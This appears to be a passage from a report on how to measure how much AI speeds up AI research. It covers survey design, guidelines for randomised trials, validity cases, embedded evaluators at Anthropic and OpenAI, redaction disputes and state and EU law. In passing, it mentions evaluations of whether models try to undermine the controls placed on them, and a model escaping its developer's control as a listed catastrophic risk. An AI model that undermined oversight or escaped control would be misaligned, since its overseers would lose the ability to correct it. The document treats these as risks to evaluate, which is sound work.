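| Item | What to state | A good report of this survey |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which kind of uplift | Value uplift, from a question about how long equally valuable work would take without AI |
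| Comparison | What people would have used instead | No AI of any kind |
| Population | Who could take part and who did | All 400 research staff, of whom 240 answered |
| Tasks | Which work counts | Everything they did in the previous two weeks, including meetings |
| Model and date | Which AI people used, and when | 5–16 October 2026, mostly the previous model, since the latest came out on 13 October |
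| Outcome and quality | How the researchers judged the work | Respondents' own opinion, with no check on quality |
| Missing data | What is missing and how much it could matter | The company reaches 2x if the 160 who didn't answer average 2.3x |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the errors it leaves out | Mean 1.8x (1.7x to 1.9x), median 1.6x, with no allowance for exaggeration |
| Step to a decision | The rule that links the result to an action | The company sees a 20% chance that uplift exceeds 2x and calls in outside reviewers at 5% |

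The good report leads to the opposite decision. The bad report used the median, which ignores how large the biggest gains are. The mean is the better average here because the threshold concerns the value of everyone's work together. For the company's 400 people to average 2x, their individual figures must add up to 800. The 240 respondents averaged 1.8x, which gives 432, so the other 160 would need to contribute 368, or 2.3 each. That isn't far above what their colleagues reported, and the latest model may have raised everyone's uplift since then.

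On the other hand, if respondents overstate the multiplier by 20%, the true uplift is 1.5x, not 1.8x. The company weighed all this in judging the chance of a crossing to be 20%, and a reader who disagrees can see which assumption to change.

### Guidelines for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, is the most detailed proposal for randomised trials. Its 33 guidelines are based on five principles. The first four come from a standard framework in social science and cover whether a study measures what it is supposed to measure, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth covers whether other people can see what the researchers did and repeat it.

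The guidelines' strictest rule lowers the threshold for statistical significance from the usual 5% to 0.5% for new causal claims. Chance alone would have to produce a result at least as extreme less than 0.5% of the time. METR's first trial wouldn't meet this threshold. Its published interval implies that chance would produce a result that extreme about 3% of the time, and a 99.5% interval would run from 5% less time with AI to 49% more. A trial needs about 70% more data to have the same chance of detecting an effect under the stricter rule.

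The rule is a good defence against false claims that AI has an effect. On its own, it would be dangerous for safety claims, because a company could more easily say that it had found no significant uplift. But the guidelines also ask for effect sizes with intervals, and a claim to have ruled out large uplift should depend on the upper end of the interval. For the returning programmers in METR's second trial, moving from a 95% to a 99.5% interval raises the upper end from 1.61x to about 1.83x, which rightly makes it harder to claim that uplift is low.

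Other guidelines deal with problems that are unusually bad in trials of AI, such as the risk that participants in the control group may secretly use it. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 40 with it, a speedup of 1.5 times. If a third of the control group uses AI, the group's average falls to 53 minutes and the measured speedup is only 1.33 times. Researchers therefore have to track what participants actually use as well as what they were told to use.

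Where participants' work affects their colleagues, the guidelines call for randomising whole teams, which requires more participants for the same precision. If 60 programmers work in teams of five, and differences between teams account for a fifth of the variation in their output, randomising whole teams gives about as much information as randomising 33 programmers individually.

The guidelines also tell researchers to fix the model version so that an update halfway through doesn't change what they are testing. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also goes out of date sooner because everyone outside the trial gets the new model. Paskov and colleagues (2026) found the same tension when they interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. According to the summary in *Principles and Guidelines*, the standard methods assume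 a stable treatment and a clean comparison, but models change quickly and so does what people can do without them. A control group with "only the internet" now gets AI answers from its search engine unless the researchers block them. Participants also vary widely in how well they use AI, so a company may learn little about its experts from an average for beginners.

Publishing data and code should help others catch some of the remaining errors. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that about a quarter of articles have non-trivial coding errors even in fields that require authors to share data and code. Full publication is difficult when a company owns the data, but the discredited MIT paper on materials discovery shows how badly an unchecked confidential dataset can mislead people.

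### What the biology trials taught

Safety researchers have run several trials to test whether AI helps novices with biology. In one, from 2025, about 150 people with little experience did laboratory work over several weeks. Roughly half had AI, and the others had only the internet. Very few people in either group completed all of the work, and the completion rates didn't differ significantly. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual parts.

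A trial should measure an outcome that participants can reach. If nearly everyone fails, it can't distinguish a useless tool from one that takes people most of the way. Researchers have learned more from the intermediate steps. A productivity trial has the same problem if it counts only finished projects and most projects take longer than the trial.

The result was also weaker than the models' scores on written biology tests might have suggested. Someone who gets a correct answer from AI still has to understand it, trust it and carry it out, so testing the model alone is a poor substitute for a trial with people. Test scores may also overstate uplift in AI research, where a model can design a good experiment that nobody has time to run.

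These results still don't show that AI was no help. When the researchers combined the tasks, their best estimate was a modest gain, with a range from a loss to more than a doubling. Companies had released better models by the time the results were published, so the trial was valuable evidence about typical novices using mid-2025 AI but couldn't rule out substantial help from later models.

### The validity case

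The guidelines for trials cover how to produce a result, while Mukundan and colleagues address what happens when someone relies on it. They propose a "validity case", a document that an institution prepares for a single claim. It states the claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the uses that the evidence supports. Independent reviewers examine the case, and the institution monitors whether it still holds.

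The procedure transfers well to productivity estimates, although it was designed for AI that judges people and the accompanying legal argument rests on dignity and privacy, which have little to do with how fast programmers work. A validity case for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code would have to show that lines of code track useful work, that AI caused the rise, and that the result applies where people want to use it. A figure for Anthropic's engineers in mid-2026 is weak evidence about a bank's engineers, or about Anthropic's own after the next model.

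With the evidence published so far, such a case might support the claim that AI has greatly increased the amount of code, but the company couldn't use the figure to show that it is below a safety threshold.

Mukundan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why collecting more data may not help. If two explanations predict the same observations, no quantity of those observations can show which is right. Ten more years of line counts couldn't separate useful code from padding, because both add lines. Capability scores alone also can't show whether AI or extra chips made Anthropic's models improve faster. Settling either question requires a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that researchers state and defend.

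The remedies may be the most useful part of a validity case. When the support for a claim fails, the institution has to narrow how it uses the claim, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions that relied on it. Commonwealth Bank did reconsider and reverse its job cuts, but only after a public dispute. A validity case would require an employer to decide beforehand which figures, such as call volumes, would make it change its decision. This is too much work for buying a few software licences, and it doesn't help much when nobody can undo the decision. For example, an AI company that stops using a model can't take back the research the model has already speeded up.

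### Better staff surveys

Companies will keep using surveys because they are quick, so they are worth improving. After reviewing Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, METR recommended a different framing, a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

A company could call the questionnaire "AI tools survey" and not say which answer would trigger safeguards. Staff who know the safety policy may still guess which one it is. The company can reduce the pressure on them by having an outsider collect the answers anonymously, and any follow-up should include everyone or a random selection, regardless of their answers.

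More precise answers would let the company average the probabilities. If 12 of 16 researchers put the chance that a model can replace a junior colleague at 1%, and the other four put it at 40%, the average is about 11%, which could easily justify more safeguards.

A larger sample gives a tighter limit on how many staff disagree. If nobody in a random sample says yes, the highest plausible share of all staff who would say yes is

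$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people who answered. With 15 answers the limit is 18%, with 60 it is 5% and with 300 it is 1%. A larger sample doesn't help if staff all misjudge AI in the same way, but a company could test for that by also asking them to estimate something it can check, such as how long a few randomly chosen tasks will take with and without AI.

### Indicators that don't depend on opinion

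METR also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would show acceleration earlier. One candidate is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a company needs less computing power to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company needed 90 units of computing power last year and needs 30 now, its algorithms have become three times as efficient. If it needs only 10, they have become nine times as efficient, which is two years of progress at the normal rate of threefold a year. This measures research results directly, but it doesn't show who or what produced them, and it can miss improvements that appear only in very large models.

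A company's spending on each input to research is another possible measure. A laboratory that spends $100 million on researchers' salaries and $50 million on running AI agents presumably thinks the agents are worth at least $50 million. Spending therefore gives a rough lower bound on the value of AI's work, unless the company is buying more than it needs in order to learn. It gives no upper bound, because a cheap agent may be worth many times its cost. The split between salaries and chips is harder to interpret because, under a formula like Greenblatt's, an efficient company keeps that split constant however much faster its researchers become.

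Public records are useful because anyone can check them. METR has classified which contributions people and AI agents made to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It has also looked for faster discovery in public records of security flaws, mathematics and algorithms. Public records can't replace data from inside a company, since the speedrun record may be broken because more people are competing, and a trick that works on a tiny model may not work on a large one.

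In November 2026, OpenAI published internal data on how well its base models predict unseen text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called this an excellent sign. METR calculated from the data that the models' errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A given fall in prediction error doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability, and bigger training runs also reduce error, so the result doesn't mean that AI progress is seven times as fast. But other people can repeat METR's calculation and debate it, which they can't do with most of the evidence on Anthropic.

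### Evaluators inside the companies

Much of the best evidence will remain private, so outsiders need someone they trust to examine it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require certain redactions.

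In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. The company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fall short. Transluce gives the clearest account of those terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

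| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Length | Eleven weeks | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Wide, including staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
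| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redactions | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results on unreleased models | METR published some | Transluce may not publish any |
| What evaluators can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected conclusions |

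Transluce's terms ban publishing results about internal models, which would be a serious problem for measuring acceleration. The best evidence that Anthropic's faster progress was more than a single jump came from its unreleased models, and METR couldn't have published it under those terms. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

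The other published terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project at OpenAI, in which six people worked for four months on whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Apollo Research may also explain publicly what limited its work. Neither project is about uplift, and OpenAI describes the programme as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the public may learn little from it about how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

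Evaluators need more than access to be reliable. Anthropic says they need expertise and independence from the company they assess, including no equity in it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, also stressed repeatable tests. METR's assessment would be hard to repeat because METR used judgement to combine confidential interviews and data. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved thought progress was about twice as fast, which suggests that some didn't. METR could publish each person's estimate without revealing any secrets, which would show readers how much the conclusion depended on who was judging.

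Researchers also disagree about what evaluators should check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check and there are no settled methods for checking them. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers can't help develop those methods.

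Cotra's objection is strong for the risk of losing control of AI, which is Apollo Research's subject, but weaker for uplift. An evaluator can test a company's claim that AI has made its models improve at less than twice their best earlier rate, provided the company defines the rate and the baseline. But the methods are still immature, and the argument for letting more people see the evidence also applies to uplift.

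### Redactions and governments

Anthropic left only five passages out of the public version of the sabotage risk report that METR reviewed in March 2026, and it gave METR an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the redactions as well as the argument, so readers had an outside opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. In November, by contrast, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

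Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Anthropic had a similar problem in April, when it credited human researchers with Mythos Preview's jump in capability. As quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, it called its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

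On 27 November, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Pip White, who runs the company's UK and Irish business, refused on 4 December. White (2026) gave the same reason as before and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

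Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason doesn't cover confidential disclosure, since a committee of MPs doesn't build AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or about other legislatures asking for the same thing. It could reduce both risks by letting a few officials with technical training read the report on its premises. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model security, could then tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

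Anthropic's policy position makes full secrecy harder to defend. White notes that Amodei has proposed legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Regulators couldn't enforce such a limit without evidence of how fast companies are progressing, so they would eventually need to see the kind of data Anthropic is now withholding.

### What the law requires

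METR publishes a guide for AI companies' staff that covers the main rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. None of these rules requires a company to measure productivity uplift or how much AI speeds up its research.

| Rules | Main duties to disclose | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | No compulsory audit, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
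| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the authorities | The Commission can evaluate models itself, and the code calls for outside evaluators with some exceptions |

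California's law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Faster AI research isn't on the list, although it could make such incidents happen sooner. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which is how AI speeds up their research.

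The law can still affect how companies report acceleration. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. A company that redacts a required document must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years. A company must also follow the framework it publishes, so a threshold for acceleration in that framework would be legally binding. The company could avoid this by putting the threshold in a separate voluntary policy.

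The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor might ask how a company measures acceleration if its framework includes an acceleration threshold, but may have no reason to ask if the framework doesn't mention acceleration.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to covering uplift. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for risks. It also names human uplift studies as one way to evaluate a model, but companies can choose other methods, such as benchmarks. Companies that sign the code agree to give their safety reports to the EU's AI Office, largely without redactions. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to demand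 the information it needs from developers to check whether they comply with the Act. The Commission may therefore be better placed than Byrne's committee to obtain evidence about acceleration, if it decides that the evidence bears on a systemic risk.
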